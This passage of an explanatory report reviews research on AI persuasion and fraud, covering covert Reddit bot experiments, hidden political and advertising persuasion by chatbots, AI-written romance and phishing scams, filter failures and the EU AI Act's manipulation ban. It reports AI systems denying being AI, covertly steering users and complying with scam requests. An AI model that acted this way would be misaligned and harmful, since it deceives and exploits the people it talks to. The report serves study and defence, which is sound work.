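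The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. After Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules and inform participants as far as possible, but that this advice wasn't binding. The moderators say the team switched from the arguments the committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting it again.

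Counting deltas also doesn't measure the harm to the forum. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Secrecy isn't always necessary for this kind of research. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) used a bot that could be openly identified as AI and still widened the range of arguments, though they didn't study whether anyone changed their mind.

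### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Experiments with willing participants provide much clearer evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

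Models were most persuasive when told to provide plenty of facts and evidence. They moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values worked less well. Personalisation added less than half a point on average, a similar result to the Reddit experiment's.

Training also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers used about 56,000 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a program that predicts which reply will change someone's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore wouldn't need a leading company's best model or the company's permission.

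But chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a chatbot designed for maximum persuasion would move people by about 16 points and get 30% of its claims wrong.

The false claims don't seem to add to the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Errors probably occur because a model producing as many claims as possible runs out of good ones. If so, a developer could reduce the errors without making the model much less persuasive.

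### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled humans could persuade people as well as AI. In the study, 6,923 people had text conversations with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. In the political experiments, the comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

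| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, and the best could win £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could see what the AI would have said in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap between them and the AI but didn't close it.

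Speed explains most of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. The experiment also used only typed conversations, which suit a chatbot better than someone who usually talks to people on their doorsteps.

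The AI also raised more money than the canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had fundraised for seven years. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. The sum at stake was small, however, and the effect had disappeared when the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later.

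Most of the change in political attitudes faded as well. Among people recontacted after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A chatbot can overwhelm someone's judgment without guilt trips or threats, through a rapid series of claims that looks like rational persuasion. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds, and nobody can examine evidence at that rate. Participants were also very poor at noticing when their partner's claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

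### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In these studies, as in Google's policy tests, researchers paid people to discuss a given subject. A company secretly trying to influence voters couldn't do that, so it would have to wait for users to raise the subject or have the chatbot bring it up, and clumsy attempts get noticed. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made headlines when it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in response to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball.

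Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and voice features and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

- The first group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
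- The second group used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The third also used the ordinary chatbot, but finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The researchers then estimated how many people would have switched sides in a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The eight weeks of hidden argument moved 1 in 100 people towards the chatbot's side, while the single open conversation moved 21 in 100. The true effect of the hidden arguments could easily be zero, since the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden arguments had a small effect that was barely statistically significant.

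The main obstacle was finding occasions to mention basic income. Although the researchers had picked an issue related to jobs and money, only a third of the first group had encountered it after five weeks. The team then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page, but 40% of that group still never saw basic income mentioned.

The arguments were also weak when they did appear. Sentences about basic income totalled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Velez and his co-authors estimate that even among people who received the hidden argument, its effect was about a fifth as large as the open conversation's. People with more openings for the chatbot to exploit heard more arguments but weren't more persuaded.

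Part of the 21-to-1 contrast comes from timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, while many people in the hidden group had last heard about basic income days or weeks earlier. If the 21 points faded as quickly as the effects in Hackenburg's two studies, about 8 would remain after a month and 3 after ten months, so the gap would be much smaller but the effect would still be more than 1 point.

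The experiment also tested only one, fairly mild method. The researchers told the chatbot to avoid arousing suspicion and hadn't trained the models to persuade. A determined company could go further, but a pushier chatbot would probably lose customers. Even with this mild method, the first group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the second group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

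This is reassuring about chatbots that drop political remarks into unrelated conversations, but less so about people who ask a chatbot how to vote, since they raise the subject themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures from late September 2026 in which about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or 10,000 in every 100 million, asked for a voting recommendation.

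### What one point would mean in an election

Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum, and all of them use a chatbot that secretly favours one side. If it persuaded 1% of them to switch to that side, 100,000 votes would change, enough to turn a 49.5% to 50.5% defeat into a win by the same margin. Few other campaign tactics could do that for so little money.

But each assumption in that example favours a large effect. If only 3 in 10 voters used the chatbot, 30,000 people would switch, which would change the result only if the sides were less than 0.6 points apart. In the experiment, the chatbot always argued against the person's own view, whereas a company backing one side would spend much of its effort on people who already agreed. Participants also had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid. Most had no firm opinion on basic income, but people feel much more strongly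 about parties and candidates.

A one-point average could come from one person in a hundred changing sides, rather than from everyone's opinion moving slightly. The experiment shows that we shouldn't estimate chatbots' effect on voters by multiplying the 21 points from a paid conversation by the number of people who use chatbots. But since the true effect may be zero, it doesn't show that a chatbot could swing even a close election.

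### Advertising inside the answer

A chatbot that sells things can promote them whenever someone asks what to buy, whereas one meant to bring up basic income may go weeks without a suitable opening.

Chatbots are expensive to run, and advertising is an obvious way to pay for them. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta are all expanding AI advertising. Users' messages help advertisers choose whom to target, since someone who asks for a quick weeknight dinner may well be a working parent.

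A company can show a labelled ad next to the model's answer, as search engines do, or move sponsored products up a list of suggestions. It can also instruct the model to recommend those products in the answer itself, which is much harder for users to spot because the ad and the advice are the same text. Users can at least see that they are being sold something when a companion app offers an upgrade.

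Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how well each approach works. They asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. Software secretly marked one in five of the books on offer as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine and others one of five leading AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

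| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books first | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide it | 41% | 10% |

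The detection score is the share of the books each person identified as promoted that really were, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. About 20% of books chosen at random would have been sponsored.

Instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, while talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The models praised sponsored books lavishly, but making the others less appealing seems to have mattered more. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the alternatives or described them in one or two flat sentences.

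Hiding the sales pitch made it less effective, as in the political experiment, because the models had to persuade less forcefully. But the hidden version's rate was still nearly double the search engine's, and only 15% of people noticed any bias.

Labelling sponsored books reduced the share of people choosing one by only about 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The true reduction might be as large as about 12 points, and the labelled version ran a couple of weeks after the unlabelled one with different participants, so the experiment doesn't prove that labels are useless. Still, most people followed a sales pitch they had been warned about. The labels didn't change how hard the chatbot pushed, and some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

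People can also overlook a label. Tang and Shin helped run an earlier experiment with 179 people, in which a chatbot worked personalised ads into its answers to everyday requests. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that 49% of participants noticed no ads even when the chatbot disclosed them.

The readers in the book experiment probably weren't much worse off. The software chose sponsored books at random, so those books were about as good as the rest. People who had been steered were just as likely as others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. The harm was mostly in how they were persuaded. After the researchers revealed the trick, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, compared with 1 point in the search group.

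Real advertisers aren't chosen at random, and a company may pay for promotion because its product is expensive or mediocre. An article in ProMarket warns that chatbots could steer people towards pricier options that are no better, and that consumer law mostly deals with false claims, omissions and recognisable adverts. A chatbot can describe one product more enthusiastically than another without saying anything false. Salvi and colleagues suggest keeping recommendations separate from commercial goals, having outsiders audit system prompts, or banning particular sales techniques. Separating recommendations from commercial goals looks the most promising, since a chatbot without instructions to sell did little steering, but nobody has tested this on a commercial service.

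### Groups of automated accounts

Advertisers can also influence a chatbot by changing what it reads. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) describes how a brand could buy an old Reddit account, post a fake positive review and buy upvotes for it at two cents each. About 40 cents' worth of upvotes would put the post in the range that chatbots tend to quote. The chatbot might then tell shoppers that Reddit users recommend the product, and neither the chatbot nor its maker would detect the deception.

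The same method works for politics. A group of fake accounts can make an unpopular opinion look normal by agreeing with one another and upvoting each other's posts. Language models remove the need to hire people to write all the posts. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold conversations with the public.

The Zurich experiment shows how little work the writing now takes. Its 34 known accounts together posted about 15 comments a day, and the slowest step was probably having a researcher read each one, which an unscrupulous operator could skip. The team's draft describes accounts that argued with individual posters rather than backing one another up, so it doesn't show how well a fake crowd works.

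### Verifying accounts and finding the fakes

Novaknown reports that Reddit asks an account to prove that a person is behind it only when Reddit already suspects a bot. Checking everyone would make large bot networks more expensive to run, but it would also end anonymity for people who need it, such as abuse survivors. It would not have stopped the Zurich team, because real people ran the team's accounts and the check does not establish who writes the comments.

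Reddit removed 21 of the 34 fake accounts, though Alpert and Adams say the order of events is unclear. That left 13, and the researchers say no forum user ever raised the possibility that AI had written the comments.

Software that analyses the text itself also has limits. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran detectors on 223,775 Reddit comments and found no sign that machine-written comments had increased faster in communities where people seek information than in others. But its main detector could reliably recognise comments from only one model, GPT-4o, so anyone trying to avoid detection could use a different model.

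Secret instructions in a popular chatbot should be easier to find, because they must change what it says. Velez and his co-authors suggest that outsiders regularly send chatbots the same questions and look for sudden changes in the answers. Auditors would need to ask about the right subject, though. The chatbot in the Velez experiment brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, so someone testing it with questions about recipes and holiday plans would have found nothing.

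Finding networks of fake accounts requires information that only the platform holds, such as which accounts log in from the same place. But outsiders can learn from the data they do get. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the persuasive tactics in 1,532 of the Zurich comments, which was possible because the researchers had disclosed their study and someone had preserved the text. Reddit has since removed the accounts and their comments, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Removal protects readers, but it also destroys evidence unless the platform keeps a copy for researchers.

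Sharing data also has risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that worked on both of Hackenburg's studies, won't release most of the transcripts from the 2026 study because they often contain personal information and could be used to train a more persuasive model. The second risk is realistic, since the reward model in the 2025 study learned which replies change people's minds from this kind of transcript.

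## Automated scams

Criminals use friendly, personal conversation to take people's savings. Romance and investment scams can involve weeks of daily messages, and until recently a person had to write every one. Language models can now write most of them, and cloned voices and altered video help scammers maintain a false identity.

People who have worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia describe AI as a routine tool there, mainly for writing and translating. It is much less clear how much AI adds to victims' losses. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints about internet crime, AI-related complaints account for about 4% of losses. But many victims can't tell whether a scammer used AI, and some scammers who used it would have succeeded anyway.

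### From a wrong number to a fake investment

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of these operations in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, and most of those had survived human trafficking. They described "romance-baiting", which combines a fake relationship with a fake investment and has three stages.

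Workers first look for targets by sending "wrong number" texts or approaching people on dating apps and social media. They ask about each person's job, family and investments, and drop anyone who has little money, replies slowly or keeps expressing doubts.

The worker then spends weeks or months building trust, posing as an attractive, successful friend or partner, messaging the target throughout the day and gradually bringing up investing. One survivor had played a woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask for details about that work.

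Finally, senior staff take over the conversation and handle the money. They lead the target to a fake trading site, which shows large profits and often allows a small withdrawal. When the target has invested much more and tries to withdraw it, the staff invent fees and technical faults to block the withdrawal.

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages of the scam. They mostly typed messages from scripts, under threat of violence if they missed their quotas. Other divisions may be organised differently, but a business like this one has an obvious reason to be interested in chat software that could do this work.

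### What AI does in the compounds

From late 2024 the researchers asked about AI in more detail. All 34 insiders interviewed after that said their operation used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a rough draft or a victim's messages and got back a polished reply, in a language they didn't speak if necessary. Most operations also used face-swapping software for brief video calls. A minority were testing further automation, such as having one worker run several AI-written conversations at once.

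None of the 34 insiders described an AI that built trust with victims entirely by itself. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than AI, and that bosses leave the final stage to their most skilled people because one mistake could waste weeks of work. The interviews ended in 2025, and cheaper models may have changed the cost comparison since. The researchers found the insiders through charities and personal contacts, so the group may not be typical.

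Voice cloning lets scammers deceive people without spending weeks building trust, because the victim already trusts the voice. Software copies someone's voice from recordings and can make it say anything the scammer chooses. A grandparent might get a call from what sounds like their grandson, saying he has had an accident and needs money immediately. According to the FBI, criminals also clone executives' voices to request payments and use fake videos of celebrities to promote investments.

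### A week of messages from an AI

Gressel's team also tested whether an AI could handle the trust-building stage alone. They asked 22 people to chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One stranger was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and told to deny being an AI. Participants believed both were human, and the conversations stayed platonic.

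On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. One participant described the AI's company as "almost addictive", much as some people describe companion apps.

The trial provides limited evidence that AI would outperform human scammers. The difference in compliance comes to about six people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game, so some participants may have preferred the AI's suggestion. The human partners also lacked a real scammer's months of practice, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The trial does show that an AI from early 2025 could pass as human for a week and become the partner someone preferred talking to.

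After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Guessing would have been right only about half the time, so participants had probably noticed real clues and explained them away, although the team attributes the result to hindsight. One participant had asked whether her new friend was using AI, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. If participants did dismiss real clues, a reminder during the conversation that the other person may be an AI could be useful, though the trial didn't test one.

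### Phishing emails to older volunteers

AI can also write the first message of a scam. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or revealing information. They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers clicked a link.

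That is 11% of the volunteers but only 4.5% of the emails, since most people received more than one. The study included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI writes better phishing messages than people do. Clicking a link also doesn't mean someone would have lost money. On the other hand, the volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful than usual.

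### When a target costs ten cents

Even if AI is no more convincing than a human scammer, it can increase the number of victims by making each attempt cheaper. A scam makes money when:

> success rate × average loss per victim > cost per target

Suppose the average victim loses $5,000. If it costs $10 to approach and talk to each target, the scammer breaks even when 1 target in 500 pays. If the cost falls to $0.10, 1 in 50,000 is enough, so it makes sense to pursue even people who would almost certainly see through the scam.

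The next table divides an invented population into three groups. The scam is equally persuasive at both prices.

| Group | People | Success rate | Income per target | Profit per target at $10 | Profit per target at $0.10 | Victims if targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | $50 | $40 | $49.90 | 100 |
| Cautious | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | $5 | −$5 | $4.90 | 1,000 |
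| Very sceptical | 100 million | 1 in 20,000 | $0.25 | −$9.75 | $0.15 | 5,000 |

At $10 a target, the scammer pursues only the trusting group and finds 100 victims. At $0.10, the scammer pursues all three groups and finds 6,100 victims, most of them from the group least likely to fall for the scam. The lower cost also makes smaller thefts worthwhile. With a success rate of 1 in 500, a scammer who pays $10 per target needs to take $5,000 from each victim to break even, but one who pays $0.10 needs only $50.

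Real costs probably haven't fallen that far. A scammer still has to pay for accounts, fake trading sites, money laundering and the senior staff who close the deal. If those cost $2 per target, automating the conversation for free would only reduce the total from $12 to $2. Protections that raise these other costs can therefore still work even when conversation costs almost nothing.

British data show a hint of this pattern. BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, reports in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* that scam attempts rose 62% in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. Across the banking industry, cases in which people were tricked into making a payment rose only 7%. Cheaper attempts aimed at less promising targets would produce such a gap, but so would better defences.

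### What people reported losing in 2025

UK Finance, which represents banks, counts cases its members have confirmed. The police figure, from the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*, covers fraud reported to a national service. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, collects reports separately from the FBI and gave its totals to Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026).

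| Source | What it counts | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | All internet crime | $20.9 billion |
| | Investment scams | $8.6 billion |
| | Romance scams | $929 million |
| FTC | All consumer fraud | $15.9 billion |
| | Investment scams | $7.9 billion |
| UK Finance | Payments people were tricked into making | £576 million |
| | Investment scams | £221.5 million |
| | Romance scams | £39.2 million |
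| City of London Police | Investment fraud | £879.8 million |

We can't add these figures together. The FBI contributes reports to the FTC's database, so the American totals overlap. The two British figures for investment fraud differ by a factor of four, depending on who is counting. A romance-baiting victim may appear under investment fraud, so the romance figures probably understate how much money scammers take through fake relationships.

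### How much of this is due to AI

In 2025 the FBI recorded $893 million in AI-related losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, which was 7% of all investment scam losses. Romance scams accounted for $19 million, or 2% of all romance scam losses. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, which can use a relative's cloned voice.

The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and the total for investment scams shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved. The FBI may be right, but there would be the same gap if most of the scammers hadn't used AI. The compound interviews are better evidence for the FBI's view, because every insider asked about AI said their operation used it. AI may well have played some part in most scams run from compounds like these.

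However, AI can be involved in a scam without adding to the victim's loss, as when a worker uses ChatGPT to correct the grammar in a message that would have worked anyway. The 4% figure is therefore probably too low as a measure of how often scammers use AI, and could be too low or too high as a measure of the losses AI causes.

Trends in losses don't establish AI's effect on scams either. British losses to investment scams rose 40% in 2025 and losses to romance scams rose 23%, which is consistent with AI making long conversations cheaper for scammers. But some of those scams began years earlier, and UK Finance attributes much of the growth in investment scams to fraudulent adverts and social media posts.

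These British figures show no sign yet of a surge in losses from voice cloning. Cloned voices should be most useful for impersonating bank staff, police officers and company bosses, but losses fell 18% for scams that impersonated banks or the police and 53% for those that impersonated bosses. Telephone banking fraud also fell by more than half, even though one of the defences against it is software that recognises customers' voices, which a clone might fool. Better warnings and declining use of telephone banking may be hiding some effect of voice cloning.

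### Why the true total is so uncertain

Many victims never report a scam, perhaps because they are ashamed or think nobody can help. The FTC cites 2021 research finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer complaints organisation. Adjusting for this underreporting, the FTC estimates that fraud could have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported.

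Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion to fraud in 2025, but the FTC estimates the true cost at between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion (Novak, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, 2026). The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how often people report very large losses. Six percent of older victims lost at least $100,000 each, and these losses made up 70% of the total (Inland News Today, *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025*, 2026).

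The estimate of total losses depends heavily on how often victims report large ones. Reported large losses came to about $2.1 billion and smaller ones to $0.9 billion. If victims reported only 4.8% of both, the true total would be roughly $62 billion. If they reported all the large losses and 4.8% of the smaller ones, it would be roughly $21 billion.

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* takes a simpler approach, multiplying the FBI's total by 7.1 to get $148.2 billion. Doing the same for AI-related complaints gives about $6.3 billion. The second figure assumes that victims of AI scams report them as often as other victims do, and it can't correct for people who reported a scam without knowing that AI was involved.

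Better numbers would require agreement on what to count. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a common definition of scams and a government-wide estimate. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

### What AI developers can block

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, with uneven results. Heiding and Lermen made 240 requests for scam messages aimed at older people, divided among six models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, complied with at least one type of request 70% of the time or more. A scammer can also reword a refused request and try again.

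Refusals work even less well against romance scams, because a request to write something kind to a lonely person looks harmless. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that developers use to detect harmful text. The best one, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 98% of tax scams and 76% of online shopping scams. None of the three correctly detected any of the 250 romance scams.

The romance conversations in that test were invented, and they stopped before anyone asked for money. Individual messages in those early stages contain little that a filter could flag. The researchers suggest checking whole conversations for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. That seems more promising, but the scammer may move the victim to a different app, or hand them to a human, before money comes up.

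Developers could also require a model to admit that it is an AI when asked. In 300 tests, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic never did so when instructed to pose as a human. This requirement would help with fully automated chats, but it would do little about a worker who copies text from ChatGPT, since the victim's question goes to the worker, who can lie.

A company can detect more scams by looking at whole accounts than by looking at single messages. A customer who writes affectionate messages to hundreds of people in six languages is suspicious even if each message is innocent. Heiding and Lermen cite OpenAI's report that it has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks.

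All these measures depend on the scammer using a company's service. Anyone can download an open model, run it on their own computers and train it not to refuse. Its developer then can't read the conversations or close the account. Some insiders' operations avoided Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, but a model running on their own machines wouldn't send data to anyone. Open models are also capable enough for scams, since Hackenburg's team trained a small one to be about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Stricter controls at the leading companies would still make scams harder for less capable criminals, but would push the better-organised ones towards open models.

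### Raising the cost of reaching people

Scammers need accounts as well as text, and social media companies and dating apps control the accounts. Compound workers often set up profiles with bought identities that cost $70 to $100. If such a profile reaches 50 people before the platform closes it, the identity alone costs $1.40 to $2 per target. Closing it after 10 people would raise that to $7 to $10. In the invented example above, a cost of $10 per target would make all but the most trusting targets unprofitable.

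Platforms and banks can also share intelligence about fraud. In one trial, a major platform's detection of fraudulent adverts improved by 30% after UK Finance gave it intelligence from banks. Seizing websites probably achieves less. The Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announced the seizure of 503 scam websites and the freezing of $700 million in cryptocurrency. One trafficking victim told Gressel's team that a copy of a trading site costs a little over $200. At that price, replacing all 503 sites would cost about $100,000, so losing access to the frozen money surely hurt the scammers much more.

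Verifying callers is harder. The FTC and its partners trace illegal calls to the internet phone companies that let them into the US network, and the agency has sent such companies more than 30 warning letters. But confirming that a number is genuine doesn't help if a scammer posing as a grandson says he has borrowed a friend's phone. Hanging up and calling the grandson's usual number is a better check, because it works however convincing the cloned voice is. For email, Heiding and Lermen recommend digital signatures that prove who sent a message. They are doubtful about AI scam detectors, since criminals can use the same models to revise a message until it gets through.

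### Stopping the payment and repaying the victim

Banks can intervene when the victim tries to pay. Many British banks check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account, and show warnings about common scams. Cases in which scammers posed as bank staff or police officers fell from about 29,400 in 2021 to 6,000 in 2025. UK Finance says warnings and publicity campaigns probably caused the fall. That is plausible, but the comparison isn't a controlled test, and UK Finance is judging its own members' work.

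Warnings work best when they contradict the scammer's story. Someone who thinks they are talking to their bank may stop when the real bank says it would never ask them to move money to a "safe account". A warning is less likely to stop someone who believes they are helping a partner, or who has watched an investment grow for weeks, because they have already decided to trust the recipient.

Delaying or refusing a payment could do more for these victims, because it gives them time to talk to someone else. British victims of romance scams made an average of 9.7 payments each, usually starting with small amounts, so a bank that steps in after the second or third can still prevent much of the loss. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked a link in Heiding and Lermen's study had recently come close to losing money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

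Bank staff can also call the police when a customer in a branch seems to be the victim of a scam. According to UK Finance, this prevented £58.8 million in losses in Britain in 2025. It can't help people who make every payment on their phones.

If a scam payment goes through, British banks must usually reimburse the victim unless they were grossly negligent, as City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* explains. In the rule's first year, victims recovered 88% of the losses it covered. But the rule applies only to transfers between UK accounts, up to £85,000, and victims must claim within 13 months. Across all payments, including those the rule doesn't cover, victims of fake bank staff and police officers got back 80% of their losses in 2025, romance victims 67% and investment victims only 48%. People can take years to realise that an investment is fake, and by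 then it may be too late to claim.

Reimbursement gives banks a reason to stop more payments, although it doesn't take money away from the scammer. Social media and phone companies in Britain don't have to reimburse victims, even though 66% of these scams start online and another 17% by phone or text. UK Finance has an obvious interest in making them share the cost, as it proposes, but a platform that had to pay for scams that began on its site would have more reason to close scammers' accounts after 10 messages instead of 50.

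## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The Act sets stricter rules for riskier AI, and breaking Article 5 carries its largest fines. But a system breaks the ban on manipulation only if it meets several conditions, including that it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Much of the manipulation described so far would probably not meet them all, and other European laws are more likely to apply to it.

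No authority appears to have brought a manipulation case under Article 5 by early December 2026. The best guide to the article's meaning is therefore the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a dispute over the law's meaning.

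### The elements of the ban

Article 5 contains two prohibitions on manipulation. Point (a) covers manipulative techniques, whoever the target is, and point (b) covers exploiting people who are easier to influence.

| Element | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
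| Purpose or effect | Either is enough | Either is enough |
| Distortion of behaviour | The technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have | The person's behaviour changes materially |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person, someone else or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person or someone else |

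A regulator has to establish every element, as well as a plausible causal link from the technique or exploitation to the changed behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm.

The Commission originally proposed a ban on only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. The European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Without that change, the ban would have missed nearly all the ways a text chatbot can manipulate or deceive people.

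Under the European Commission's guidelines, an AI system can break the ban even if nobody meant it to manipulate, although the ban uses the word "purposefully". The system may have picked up manipulative tactics from its training data, or learned them because they earned better ratings, as the models did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so a guilt trip could qualify.

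The ban exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the company took appropriate steps to prevent significant harm. Similarly, a chatbot's factual mistakes may not count as deception if the company warned users about them, added safeguards and kept the chatbot out of sensitive areas such as health.

Point (b) protects children under 18, older people, people with disabilities and people in situations such as extreme poverty. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt can also count. The Commission excludes loneliness because it considers it something anyone may experience, though a system that exploits lonely people could still violate point (a). Adults who use companion apps may therefore be lonely without being protected by point (b).

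The test for distorted behaviour draws on consumer law. A regulator has to prove only that the technique was likely to impair the judgment of an average member of the group it targeted, not that a particular person changed their mind. If the system tailors its manipulation to each user, the regulator can consider a specific individual instead.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Bruises and temporary discomfort generally don't count, but serious injury or illness does. Responsibility also depends on whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. A company isn't responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in their own life that the company couldn't have known about.

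### Who must comply, and who enforces the ban

The ban applies to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them in their work. The meal-planning company that wanted to keep its customers would be a deployer, and might also be a provider if it offered the chatbot under its own name. Companies outside the EU must comply if they offer their systems there or people in the EU use the output. The Act exempts some free, open-source AI from other duties but not from this ban.

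People who use AI privately aren't deployers under the AI Act, but crime never counts as private use. A scammer who clones a grandson's voice could therefore break the ban, although the Act probably won't deter someone who already risks prison for fraud. The duty on providers is more useful here, because the European Commission expects the maker of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, including misuse by others.

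The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be €700 million.

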